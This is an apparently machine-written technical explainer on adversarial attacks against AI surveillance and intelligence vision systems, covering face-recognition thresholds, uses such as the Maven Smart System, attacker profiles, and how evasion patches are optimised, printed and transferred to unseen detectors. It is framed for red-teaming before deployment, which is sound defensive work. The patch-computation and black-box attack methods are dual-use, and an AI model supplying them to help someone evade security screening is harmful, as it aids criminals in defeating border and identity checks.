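# Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance, and How to Red-Team Intelligence Vision Systems Before Deployment

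## How a surveillance system recognises people and objects

AI surveillance is the use of machine-learning software to find, follow and identify people and objects in images from street cameras, border gates, drones and satellites. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the scene or the image that causes the software to make a mistake. Some attacks use an adversarial patch, a visible printed pattern, confined to one area, that an attacker has computed to mislead a model. Others need no computing, and a hat and scarf, or a tarpaulin over a vehicle, may be enough. Agencies that intend to rely on these systems have an interest in finding the weaknesses before an opponent does. A red team is a group that attacks a system on its owner's behalf to find those weaknesses.

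Most surveillance software runs several models in sequence, each working on the output of the one before. An attacker has to make only one of them fail, and the consequences depend a good deal on which one.

### From camera frame to alert

A detector is a model that finds objects or people in an image. Given a frame from a camera above a station entrance, it outputs a list of boxes, each with a label such as "person" or "car" and a confidence score. The software discards boxes that score below a set level, so later stages of the system have no record of a person whose box scores too low.

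The tracker links boxes from successive frames that seem to belong together, based on position, movement and often appearance, and produces one path for each person or object. Because a camera records many frames a second, a detector that misses a person once usually finds them again a moment later, and the tracker can bridge the gap. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) centres its review of the field on the point that an attack that suppresses a detector in one frame may achieve little if the system recovers the person's identity over time. Many night-time systems also combine an ordinary camera with a thermal one, so a pattern that works in visible light may not hide a person from the thermal camera.

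The chain may end here for a vehicle or an aircraft, with a label, a position and a path, but for a person it can continue to the face. A face detector draws a tighter box around the face. Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026) point out in *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition* that this step can fail because of lighting, partial obstruction or facial expression. Face alignment then locates landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth within the cropped image and produces an image of the face in a standard frontal position.

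A neural network called the feature extractor then turns the aligned picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the face. Engineers train the extractor on pairs of photographs. The training procedure adjusts the network to make the two embeddings more similar when the photographs show the same person and less similar when they show different people. After training on millions of photographs, the network can compare faces that were never in its training set. Such training is expensive, and many companies and government agencies buy or license a finished extractor instead, according to Wenger, Shan and colleagues' *SoK*, a survey of tools for evading face recognition.

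In the last automatic step, the system compares the new embedding with those in the watchlist, which the same extractor has computed from reference photographs of enrolled faces. If the new embedding is similar enough to one of them, the system issues an alert, usually with the two pictures side by side, and a human reviewer decides whether to act on it. Some operators also add the new picture to the reference database. Wenger and colleagues report that US Customs and Border Protection does this with pictures of travellers from abroad. Adding pictures can improve later searches, though a wrong match stored this way could presumably make them less accurate.

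### Similarity scores and the match threshold

A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings *a* and *b*:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The result is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. The match threshold is the score above which the system treats two embeddings as belonging to the same person. Suppose a woman on the watchlist walks into the station and her face scores 0.62 against her reference photograph. The system reports a match if the operator has set the threshold at 0.40, but not if it is set at 0.65.

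Developers choose their own scales for scores, some from 0 to 1 and others from 300 to 10,000, so the score of 0.62 does not mean a 62% chance that she is the right person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the main public tests of face recognition, warns against reading scores as probabilities in *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*. A threshold that suits one version of a product may not suit the next.

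Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for another. The scores below are invented, but the pattern is general.

| Who is in front of the camera | Score | Threshold 0.40 | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled woman, facing the camera | 0.62 | Match | Match | Missed |
| Enrolled woman, head turned | 0.44 | Match | Missed | Missed |
| Stranger who resembles her | 0.47 | False match | No match | No match |
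| Unrelated stranger | 0.08 | No match | No match | No match |

No setting gets all four right, because the lookalike scores higher than the woman with her head turned. Better software can score the woman above the lookalike, but the operator can only choose which kind of error to have more of. According to NIST, operators usually do this by fixing a tolerable rate of false alarms, for instance to limit how many candidates go to human reviewers.

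A system normally applies one threshold to everyone, but error rates differ between demographic groups. In one NIST example, the false alarm rate for East Asian women was about 200 times that for East European women. Part of the gap arose because the test gallery held more than three times as many East Asian women, which created more chances of a false match. The figure therefore should not be applied to other watchlists. Singal (2026) reported in September, in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, that demographic differences persisted in NIST's latest results.

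### Verification and identification

Verification is a one-to-one comparison, as when software checks a traveller's live face against their passport photograph. Identification is a one-to-many comparison, in which the software compares a face with every entry in a gallery to find out who the person is, if the gallery includes them. Watchlist surveillance is a form of identification, which is harder than verification because a stranger has to score low against every entry to avoid a false match.

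Verification and identification have separate error rates. In verification, the false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that score below the threshold, and the false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that reach it. In identification, the miss rate (formally the false negative identification rate) is the share of searches for enrolled people that fail to return the right entry at or above the threshold. The false alarm rate (false positive identification rate) is the share of searches for people outside the gallery that return anyone.

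Simple arithmetic connects the two. If each comparison has a false match probability *f*, and the comparisons are independent, a search of *N* entries produces a false alarm with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

which is close to *N* × *f* while that product is small. With a false match rate of one in a million, a watchlist of 1,000 people gives a false alarm in about one search in 1,000, and a watchlist of 10,000 in about one search in 100. Against 12 million people practically every search would return a stranger. Real comparisons are not quite independent, but the direction holds, and so a very large gallery needs a much stricter threshold or a different way of working.

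Police investigators often drop the threshold, ask for a ranked list of the most similar faces and examine it themselves. This can considerably reduce the number of people missed. *FRVT 1:N Identification*, by the software vendor Neurotechnology, reports NIST results from March 2023 in which one algorithm missed 0.65% of enrolled people when the right face had to clear a threshold and 0.13% when it only had to come first in the list. This approach is hard to use with a live camera, because somebody would have to read a list for every passer-by.

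### What an attacker can aim for

A hiding attack makes the detector miss a person or object, so the system produces no path, face picture or embedding, and nothing prompts a reviewer to look. The recording still shows the person to anyone who watches it. If an attacker hides only their face, the system still draws a box around them and records their path, but it cannot match their face against the watchlist.

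Dodging alters the face's embedding so that the system detects the face but fails to match it to its owner at the comparison step. In the station example, the woman has to lower her score from 0.62 to below 0.40, a drop of more than 0.22. If the operator has raised the threshold to 0.50 to avoid false matches with lookalikes, a drop of just over 0.12 is enough. A stricter threshold therefore makes dodging easier, so dodging results are hard to interpret without the threshold.

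Impersonation targets the same two stages but is more demanding, because the embedding must be close to that of one chosen person. It is the natural aim at a passport gate or secure door, where a match grants entry. Most people facing a watchlist camera would rather match nobody, although an attacker might want to send the police after someone else. A stricter match threshold makes impersonation harder. Terminology varies between papers. Petrelli and colleagues use "dodging" only for being mistaken for any other person, and call non-recognition "evasion".

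An attacker can also make the detector report people or objects that are not there. Dela Cruz and colleagues describe how these false detections can flood a system or distract its operators. An attack on the tracker may leave the boxes in each frame roughly right but still cause an identity switch, in which the tracker assigns one person's path to another. Tests that count only missed boxes would not detect this failure.

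### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has access to the target model's internals and can calculate how each small change to an image would affect the score. A black-box attacker lacks this access but may be able to submit images and observe the model's answers. A black-box attacker who gets no feedback has to prepare the attack on another model and hope it also works on the target. Transfer is the success of an attack on a model other than the one for which it was computed.

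Someone walking past a street camera is normally a black-box attacker with no feedback. Wenger and colleagues find that designers of evasion tools generally assume that the user has no special access to the system, and that the system operates at scale and is not looking for that user in particular. Most of the tools are not built to withstand closer attention. The last assumption is wrong when an intelligence service is hunting a named person, so published success rates may overstate the evader's chances. However, the trade in licensed extractors favours the evader. If many agencies run the same commercial model, an opponent may be able to buy it, or something close to it, and practise against it.

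### Attacks and ordinary failures

Surveillance cameras routinely fail to recognise people who aren't trying to evade them, so a missed match is weak evidence that a disguise works if the camera would have missed the person anyway. In its 2019 *Face Recognition Vendor Test*, NIST attributed the remaining errors of the best algorithms largely to ageing, facial injury and poor image quality. Camera position also matters. Petrelli and colleagues had 14 volunteers in various disguises walk past cameras in a corridor, in a hall and at a control gate. Recognition performed poorly in the corridor and the hall, and a larger follow-up with 39 people concentrated on the gate.

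Ordinary failures can also produce false matches, even when nobody is trying to impersonate anyone. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* recounts the case of Christopher Gatlin, who spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit. US police arrested him after a search with a grainy picture of a hooded, partly obscured face.

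An adversarial example differs from these cases because someone has deliberately altered the input to make the model get it wrong. The resulting error can be the same, since a cap can cause a miss whether it is worn to block the sun or to evade the camera. But ordinary failures affect whoever happens to be badly lit, while attacks come from the people the operator most wants to find, who can repeat whatever works. The average miss rate is therefore a poor guide to how a system will perform against someone trying to fool it.

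### How accurate face recognition is now

NIST tests algorithms that developers submit to its Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE). Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* summarises the one-to-one results as of 19 October 2026, with one algorithm for each of 451 developers. The percentages below are false non-match rates.

| Photographs compared | False match rate | Best | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
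| Two mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Two mugshots, 12 or more years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa photo and border photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| The same, head angles 45° or more apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border photos | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border photo and unattended kiosk photo | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

The best algorithms compare good photographs almost without error, and a large difference in head angle makes them only slightly less accurate. The same difference makes the median developer's algorithm miss about five times as many matches, so the claim that "face recognition is 99.8% accurate" may be true of the best algorithm but badly wrong for the product an agency has bought. Even the best algorithm fails in about one in 30 attempts with kiosk photographs, in which many heads tilt downwards and some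 faces are partly cut off.

All these people were cooperating, or at least sitting for a photograph. NIST's March 2023 results also covered press-style pictures of people who made no effort to face the camera. On those pictures, the best algorithm missed 2.93% of true matches at a false match rate of one in 100,000. None of the six current scenarios includes such pictures.

For one-to-many searches, ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives the Japanese company NEC a miss rate of 0.15% at a false alarm rate of one in 1,000. The French vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it led most of NIST's one-to-many scenarios, including a search of 12 million identities, and had cut its errors in matching visa and border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. The announcement gives no error rates. The leaders are also getting closer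 in accuracy, according to Singal's *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (2026).

Figures from live cameras are much scarcer. Petrelli and colleagues cite two British police exercises. In a 2018 trial, 8 of the system's 42 matches (19%) were correct. In a 2022 study on London streets in summer sunshine, the system recognised 89% of a group of enrolled volunteers, missing about one in nine without any attack. The first percentage is the share of alerts that were right and the second is the share of enrolled people whom the system found, so the two aren't directly comparable, although Petrelli and colleagues call the change an impressive increase. In the 2022 study, the false alarm rate was 0.002% for a watchlist of 1,000 people and 0.017% for one of 10,000. At those rates, 100,000 passers-by would set off about 2 false alerts with the shorter list and 17 with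 the longer one.

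## What intelligence services use machine vision for and who would want to fool it

Intelligence services collect far more imagery than people can look at. In 2022 an executive of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the government and the armed forces. In *LTG Bredenkamp Witness Statement*, its director expects its incoming data to more than triple by fiscal year 2032. Software therefore increasingly screens images first, and people may never see what it passes over. Most of the public detail concerns American systems.

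### Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, recalls in *Written Statement for the Record* that analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days looking for tiny anomalies in the feeds. Maven's engineers trained detectors to find vehicles, equipment and people in the footage and point analysts to them.

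The name Maven now covers both these detection models and a much larger software platform. NGA took over the imagery side of Maven, including its detectors, in January 2023, according to the agency's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. The software company Palantir built the platform, called the Maven Smart System, which displays detections on a shared map alongside radar, intercepted signals, documents and other feeds. The version used by US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. According to CSIS, a user can, in this one program, select a target that a model has marked with a yellow box, compare the available weapons, order a strike and watch the result.

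The Maven Smart System had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, a Pentagon official told Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. NATO's version became fully operational on 22 June, according to Rozouvan (2026), in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*. In October, the US Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands. In late November, the system was under the Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office, the new name of its Chief Digital and AI Office. Spokespeople would not confirm who directs the programme, according to Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. This matters for testing because someone with authority over the programme has to act on a red team's findings.

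Stanley credits the system with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran. That count does not show how many targets came from machine vision rather than other feeds, or how many real targets the detectors missed. NGA reports improving its models to "meet or exceed" human performance, but its page gives no error rates. The Kyiv Independent reported mixed results for Maven in Ukraine, where US officers first tried it in a conventional ground war.

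Staff savings are easier to document. According to an assessment that CSIS quotes, a US Army targeting cell of about 20 people performed as well in exercises in 2023 and 2024 as a cell of more than 2,000 did in the Iraq war. The smaller cell also has far fewer people who might notice something the software missed.

### Change detection and tracking from above

Change detection compares a new image with a baseline of the same place and flags the differences, such as new construction or extra trucks at a depot. Shelby Pierson, in *Sensing the Threat*, describes change detection as one of two proven uses of machine vision in intelligence. The other is persistent monitoring, which follows vehicles, ships or missile launchers over time.

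Pierson, a former director for analysis at NGA, says US agencies still do most of their imagery work by hand. Pierson's paper, published in August 2026, argues for faster adoption, and its information stops at 7 January, before the war with Iran and the doubling of Maven's users, so it may understate current use. In July, however, NGA was still looking for companies to automate worldwide change detection for its maps. Vance (2026) reported in *NGA Launches CSO Seeking AI-Powered Global Foundation GEOINT Change Detection Solutions* that working out where meaningful changes had occurred remained labour-intensive.

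NGA also wants software to notice activity that nobody has specified in advance. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then its director, gave the examples of a truck in an unexpected place and a weapons factory that suddenly becomes busy or quiet in Defense One's *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats*. Such software is harder to test than a tank detector because there is no fixed list of right answers.

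Some of the detectors belong to suppliers. An NGA official said in Defense Daily's *Vast Majority Of Luno Contracts Use Artificial Intelligence, NGA's Commercial Chief Says* that 85% to 90% of the contracts awarded under Luno, the agency's programme for buying commercial monitoring, involve some form of AI. An agency that buys the finished analysis may have no access to the model behind it, which would limit its red team to black-box tests.

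According to Pierson, China has gone further with ships. Its systems in the South China Sea combine satellite images, coastal sensors and the identification signals that ships broadcast. They establish what traffic is normal and flag loitering, changes of formation and new construction. Because the warnings depend on changes in behaviour, the systems do not have to classify every vessel correctly. If a painted pattern altered a ship's label in one image, other sensors could still pick up its position and course. NGA also describes a radar that detects moving objects by the frequency shift of the returning signal, which paint does not change.

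### Face search at borders and in collected media

A watchlist search at a border can pick out someone travelling under a false name. An analyst can run the same search on faces in photographs from a seized phone or a social media account.

Much less is public about intelligence agencies' use of face search than about Maven. Pierson does not discuss face recognition. NGA collects photographs from social media to confirm events, and the Kyiv Independent reports that Russian soldiers' Instagram feeds went into Maven, but neither account mentions a search for faces.

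The two settings give an evader different opportunities. A traveller knows where the camera is and can prepare for it, but has to show their face. Someone in the background of a friend's photograph had no reason to prepare, and cannot disguise their face in it once an agency has the picture.

### Why deception does more damage here than in commerce

Most commercial systems look at things that nobody is trying to hide. In an interview with The Cipher Brief, Whitworth compared NGA's work with the automated face check at US airports, where travellers want to be recognised and the face fills about 80% of the picture. NGA's targets are being concealed by their owners and fill about 0.02% of the picture, which is a patch about 140 pixels square in an image 10,000 pixels on each side.

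Opponents also adapt, and Pierson warns that a model trained on a fixed set of images can quickly become obsolete as they modify equipment and practise deception. The problem is worst in targeting, where telling a T-72 tank from a T-90 can matter legally as well as militarily. Updating the model requires new labelled images, which the opponent is trying to stop anyone from collecting.

The damage from an attack on a detector is hard to see when the target is rare. Suppose a service searches 10,000 images for a mobile missile launcher, and 20 of them show one. Its detector flags 95% of those 20 images (its recall) and 1% of the rest (its false alarm rate). The opponent then conceals launchers well enough to cut recall to 50%, puts out decoys that raise the false alarm rate to 5%, or does both.

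| Situation | Launchers sent to an analyst | False alarms | Images to check | Launchers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deception | 19 | About 100 | 119 | 1 |
| Concealment | 10 | About 100 | 110 | 10 |
| Decoys | 19 | About 500 | 519 | 1 |
| Both | 10 | About 500 | 510 | 10 |

Concealment shortens the queue from 119 images to 110. An analyst would have no reason to find this odd, because the number of false alarms typically varies by about 10 between batches by chance. An analyst who trusts the 95% recall measured before deployment would estimate from 10 confirmed launchers that there are about 11 in total, when there are 20.

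The service could audit the images the detector passed over, but only about one in 1,000 of them shows a launcher. A random sample of 1,000 images, nine times as many as in the queue, would have roughly a two in three chance of including at least one. The auditor would then have to recognise the launcher, which should be possible if it carries a pattern that fools only the model, but perhaps not if it is under a good camouflage net.

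Decoys add images to the review queue. At two minutes an image, the work grows from about four hours to more than 17. The operator may respond by raising the confidence score required for a detection, but the system will then also miss some real launchers, even if the decoys hide none of them.

An intelligence service may not learn that its model missed a launcher until the launcher fires, whereas a business often learns of its errors eventually through customer complaints or financial losses. Human review in Maven doesn't catch missed objects, because users validate the labels the models produce, and a missed object has no label. NGA routinely issues some machine-generated intelligence without even that review, and attaches a notice that no human hands have touched it, according to Executive Gov's *NGA Adopts Standardized Disclosure for AI-Generated Intel*. The notice can help readers decide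 how far to trust a detection, but it can't help them find objects the model missed.

Detection errors can also affect more of the later analysis than they used to. CSIS cites a former Maven technology chief who said that language models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns in them over time. Those patterns would leave out any launchers the detector had missed.

### Who the attackers are

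An attacker's strength depends on what they know about the system, how much they can spend and how often they can try. Someone who can test 50 designs and keep the best is much more dangerous than someone who can walk past a camera only once. No public source measures these resources across attackers, so the entries below are judgements.

| Attacker | Knowledge | Money | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
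| State | Own detectors and satellites; perhaps a stolen or purchased copy of the target model | Large | Practically unlimited in rehearsal, few with confirmed results |
| Armed group | Published research, free detectors, experience of past strikes | Small to moderate | Few, and a failure can be fatal |
| Organised criminals | Experience of particular border posts and cameras, sometimes corrupt insiders | Moderate to large | Many, if they can send expendable couriers |
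| People protecting their privacy | Public tools and advice | Small | Few each, though a tool's maker can run many |

States are the most capable of the groups that would want to fool these systems, and they already treat an opponent's image analysis as a target. In military and intelligence usage, counter-AI means measures that degrade or deceive an opponent's AI. NGA leads a group of government, allied and industry partners that works against adversaries' geospatial intelligence. A state can photograph its own vehicles from above and test coverings on its own detectors, but it has trouble learning whether they fool an opponent. If nobody strikes a covered launcher, the covering may have worked, or the other side may have seen the launcher and chosen to wait.

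An armed group can download a detector and fly a cheap drone over its own position to see what the model detects. This is a basic white-box test, though the downloaded model may differ a good deal from the one used against the group. Learning from real operations is more dangerous, since the group may discover that a method has failed only when a strike hits.

Smugglers and document forgers usually face a fixed system at a known place. They may get clear feedback, because a gate either opens or sends the traveller to an officer. A group that can keep operating after losing couriers can gradually learn what the gate accepts. Criminals are also the most likely to want to impersonate someone else.

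People who want privacy mostly have nothing against intelligence services. Their tools are generally designed for users whom nobody is hunting in particular, so one person in a scarf patterned to fool cameras is a weak opponent. But the tools are public, and a better-funded attacker can build on them. Treating the scarf as a sign of hostile intent would also be a mistake, since most wearers presumably just dislike being tracked.

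### Would a tarpaulin be cheaper?

Opponents hid things from cameras long before anyone computed patterns to fool vision models. Before its 1998 nuclear tests, India had crews work mainly at night and return equipment to its usual place by morning, and US intelligence failed to give warning. Serbian forces put out dummy tanks for NATO's aircraft in 1999. Such methods require no knowledge of a model and can fool both people and software. A computed pattern has to work at different distances and viewing angles and in different weather, usually against a model its designer has never seen. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, regards such attacks as unproven in operational settings. An opponent who can hide equipment in a building would probably do better to do that than to rely on a computed pattern.

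The old methods have drawbacks, though. A launcher has to leave cover to fire, and a ship has to leave it to sail. Osama bin Laden kept out of sight for years behind high walls in Abbottabad, but he still needed a courier, and the CIA found the compound by following the courier. Covering an object can also attract attention, because software can flag a new tarpaulin as a change. It can flag fresh paint too, so painting on a computed pattern has the same problem.

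Adversarial patterns are most useful when an object must stay in view and software screens the image before a person does. Strange markings on an aircraft parked on an open apron would puzzle an analyst, but the analyst may never see them if the detector does not report the aircraft. The incentive to use patterns should therefore grow as agencies let software do more of the initial screening, as Pierson recommends.

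An opponent also doesn't have to choose between camouflage nets and computed patterns, which weakens the objection. An army that already buys nets could print a pattern on them for little extra cost per net, once it has paid for the design. If the pattern fails against the real system, the net still works as ordinary camouflage. A state would therefore need only a small improvement over a plain net to justify adding the pattern.

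A tester should therefore start with tarpaulins, nets, sheds and dummies, since nearly every opponent can afford them. A detector that misses half the launchers under ordinary netting has a serious problem even without an adversarial pattern. If the opponent is a state, the tester should also try a net and a printed pattern together and compare the result with the net alone. Otherwise the tester could attribute a miss to the pattern when the net alone would have caused it.

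## How a misleading pattern is computed and carried into the physical world

An attacker usually computes a misleading pattern using a copy of some detector and a set of photographs. The procedure is much the same whether the pattern ends up on a hat, a coat or the roof of a lorry. Published attacks often become much less effective once the pattern is printed, taken outdoors and filmed by someone else's camera.

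### Why small changes add up

A model can be very sensitive to changes that are tiny at each pixel, provided that they all push its score the same way. The simplest case is a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value *x* by a fixed weight *w* and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels with values between 0 and 1, and the weights have an average size of 0.1. The attacker lowers each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and raises each pixel that has a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the score, by 0.001 on average, so together they lower it by 1,000 × 0.001 = 1.0. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by only about 0.03 if the weights are all of similar size. This helps explain why ordinary camera noise seldom has the same effect.

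Many models use the logistic function, an S-shaped curve, to turn the score into a probability. If the score falls from 0.5 to −0.5, the probability falls from 62% to 38%, which is enough to change the answer. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which changing each input value by 0.5 raises the probability of a wrong label from 12% to 82%.

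For small changes to the input, a neural network behaves roughly like a linear model, with the gradient in place of the weights. The gradient lists how quickly the score would change if each pixel changed, and software can calculate it in one backward pass through the network. The fast gradient sign method then moves every pixel by the same small amount in the harmful direction. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps and recalculate the gradient after each.

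*Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a network classified a photograph as a robin with 98% confidence. After an attack that changed no pixel by more than 4/255 of the brightness range, too little for a person to see, the network gave it a different label. Near-linearity may not fully explain such errors. Guesmi and colleagues report that researchers have not agreed on an explanation, and that some blame gaps in the training data.

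### From one image to a patch that works in many

Someone walking past a camera cannot adjust every pixel by 4/255, and the camera probably wouldn't capture such faint changes anyway. The adversarial patch, which Brown and colleagues introduced in 2017, lets an attacker change the colours as much as they like, but only in one small area. *From Vulnerability to Robustness* (2025), a survey of patch attacks, describes how this first patch misled image classifiers and DPatch extended the idea to detectors. In 2019, Thys and colleagues used a printed patch to evade a person detector.

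A printed patch has to work in pictures that nobody has taken yet. The attacker therefore looks for the patch that does best on average:

*P*\* = arg min over *P* of { E[ *L*(*f*(*A*(*P*, *x*, *t*))) ] + α · NPS(*P*) + β · TV(*P*) }

- *P* is a patch, a grid of colour values that the attacker can choose, and *P*\* is the best one.
- *x* is a training photograph of the kind of object to be hidden, picked at random from a collection.
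- *t* is a random choice of rotation, size, lighting and position.
- *A*(*P*, *x*, *t*) is the photograph with the patch pasted in, after those transformations.
- *f* is the detector, and *L* is the loss, a number that the attacker wants to make small. For hiding, it can be the highest confidence score that the detector gives the object.
- E is the average over photographs and transformations.
- NPS and TV are penalties for unprintable colours and for roughness, and α and β set how much each one counts.

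Researchers call this averaging "expectation over transformation". The program typically starts from random colours, pastes the patch into a few photographs and runs the detector. It then uses the gradient to adjust the colours, and repeats the cycle thousands of times. Other aims need only a different loss. For dodging, *L* can be the similarity between the wearer's embedding and their own reference embedding. For impersonation, the attacker instead raises the similarity to the chosen person.

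A patch meant to work on all vehicles and from all views is less effective than one fitted to a single picture. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) measured the difference by testing both kinds of patch on the same 24 simulated aerial pictures of vehicles. The target was a segmentation model, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes.

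| Patch | Attack success rate | Vehicle pixels lost outside the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to one picture, any colours | 100% | 47.0% |
| Fitted to one picture, printable | 100% | 26.2% |
| For all pictures, any colours | 58% | 6.5% |
| For all pictures, printable | 42% | 3.0% |

A patch fitted to one picture can make a vision system miss a vehicle even well outside the area the patch covers, while a patch designed to work on many pictures mostly affects the pixels it covers. A striking before-and-after picture is therefore weak evidence of a patch's effectiveness unless the same patch also worked on other pictures.

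The choice of transformations also matters, though its effect can be hard to judge. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) added simulated rain, fog and snow to the training pictures and concluded that this did not help. A patch on the vehicle's roof cut the detector's confidence by 73% when trained without the weather and by 54% when trained with it. But the weather-trained patch was stronger when measured by mean average precision (mAP), a summary of detection accuracy from 0 to 100. The detector scored 4.1 against it and 6.0 against the patch trained without weather, and the weather-trained patch was also stronger by this measure in their other comparisons. Whether adding weather helps therefore depends on whether one cares about average confidence or the detector's final output.

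In the same tests, the detector scored 56.2 on clean pictures, 20.0 when the vehicles carried a patch of random colours, and 6.0 when the patch was optimised. Most of the drop therefore came from covering part of the vehicle, which requires no optimisation.

### Printable colours and smooth areas

Without the two penalties, the program can choose colours and details that exist only on a screen. The non-printability score (NPS) measures how far each pixel's colour is from the nearest colour in a list of printable colours. It prevents the patch from relying on, for example, a brilliant green that the printer would replace with a duller one.

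Total variation, TV, measures how sharply the colours change between neighbouring pixels. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) defines it as the average over all pixels of

√[ (*p*ᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − *p*ᵢ,ⱼ)² + (*p*ᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − *p*ᵢ,ⱼ)² ]

where *p*ᵢ,ⱼ is the value of the pixel in row *i* and column *j*. A flat area of colour contributes nothing to this sum, and a checkerboard of single pixels contributes a great deal. The penalty prevents the patch from relying on fine speckle that the printer would smear or the camera would blur. The attacker has to set both penalties with some care, because a patch that is perfectly smooth and dull would also be harmless.

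### Attacking a model from outside

A black-box attacker cannot calculate the target's gradient, so they usually compute the pattern on a substitute model, such as a free detector from the internet. If they can query the target, they can also submit many images, record the outputs and train a model to imitate the target.

Substitutes work better when they resemble the target. *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection* (Bayer, Münch and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which attacks transferred better the more the two models' training images overlapped. In *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019), patches also remained effective against retrained versions of the detectors they targeted. An agency that buys a well-known public detector and retrains it on its own imagery should not assume that retraining protects it from these attacks.

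A patch is much less effective when it is computed on a poor substitute for the target model. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) tested patches computed on image classifiers, which do not locate objects, against four versions of the YOLO detector family from YOLOv8 to YOLOv11. The patches lowered mAP by only three to four points. Adding noise to the pictures increased the drop to between 17 and 21 points, but the comparison does not include noise alone, so the patch may account for little of that drop.

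An attacker can also compute a patch that lowers the sum of the losses of several substitute models, which makes the patch less likely to depend on a peculiarity of one model. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that patches computed on two detectors together substantially weakened other detectors that were not used to compute them. Using several models is not always better than using one, however. In the 2019 experiments, patches computed on a group of models did better than those computed on the detector Faster R-CNN but worse than those computed on YOLO.

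An attacker who can query the target repeatedly may not need a substitute model. They can change the patch slightly, submit the picture, and keep the change if the score falls. A patch of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 colour values, too many to test one at a time, so practical methods search over something smaller, such as the patch's position. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2025) describes a face attack that cut the number of queries from thousands to dozens by choosing position and pattern together. Some methods work even when the target returns a label but no score.

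Query-based attacks can work against detectors with different designs. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) reports strong results against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN and substantial ones against YOLOS, which uses the transformer design common in language models. It also warns that an attack can improve on average across transformations without improving as much on the plain camera view.

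### What is lost between the computer and the street

Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, put patches on pictures of five objects, including a car and a cup. The average confidence of two detectors fell from 0.97 to 0.66. When the team printed the same patches and stuck them on the objects, confidence fell only to 0.90. The printed patches lost more than three quarters of the effect, even though the team used a $35,000 printer and placed the camera half a metre away. The patches came from a software library's default settings, and the detectors were old, so a careful attacker could probably do better.

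The team blamed colour errors and camera noise, and found that 99% of pixels differed between the digital and printed patches. That figure overstates the problem, because 78% of pixels also differed between photographs of an unchanged scene taken 30 seconds apart. To compensate, the team projected each version of the patch onto the object, photographed the result and adjusted the patch using the photograph. The computation then accounts for these errors, but the object has to stay still and the attacker has to set up a projector in front of it.

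**Printing.** Most studies set the printability penalty with a standard list of colours. Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned 216 colours on their own printer, and found the results on average 46% less colourful than requested. Over three repeated runs, restricting the patch to colours the printer could produce made it stronger against three of six segmentation models and weaker against two of four detectors. Which hues were available mattered more than how vivid they were. Three palettes with equal numbers of colours and similar lightness and colourfulness gave success rates from 3.5% to 13.6%. Reprinting a published pattern on a different printer may therefore make it considerably stronger or weaker.

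Clothing folds, unlike a flat vehicle panel, and a fold can hide part of the pattern or distort the rest. *DAP* (Guesmi et al., 2024) simulated creases while computing a patch for clothing, and reported 82% success in digital tests and 65% in physical ones. The two figures come from different detectors, so the difference between them does not measure how much success is lost between digital and physical tests.

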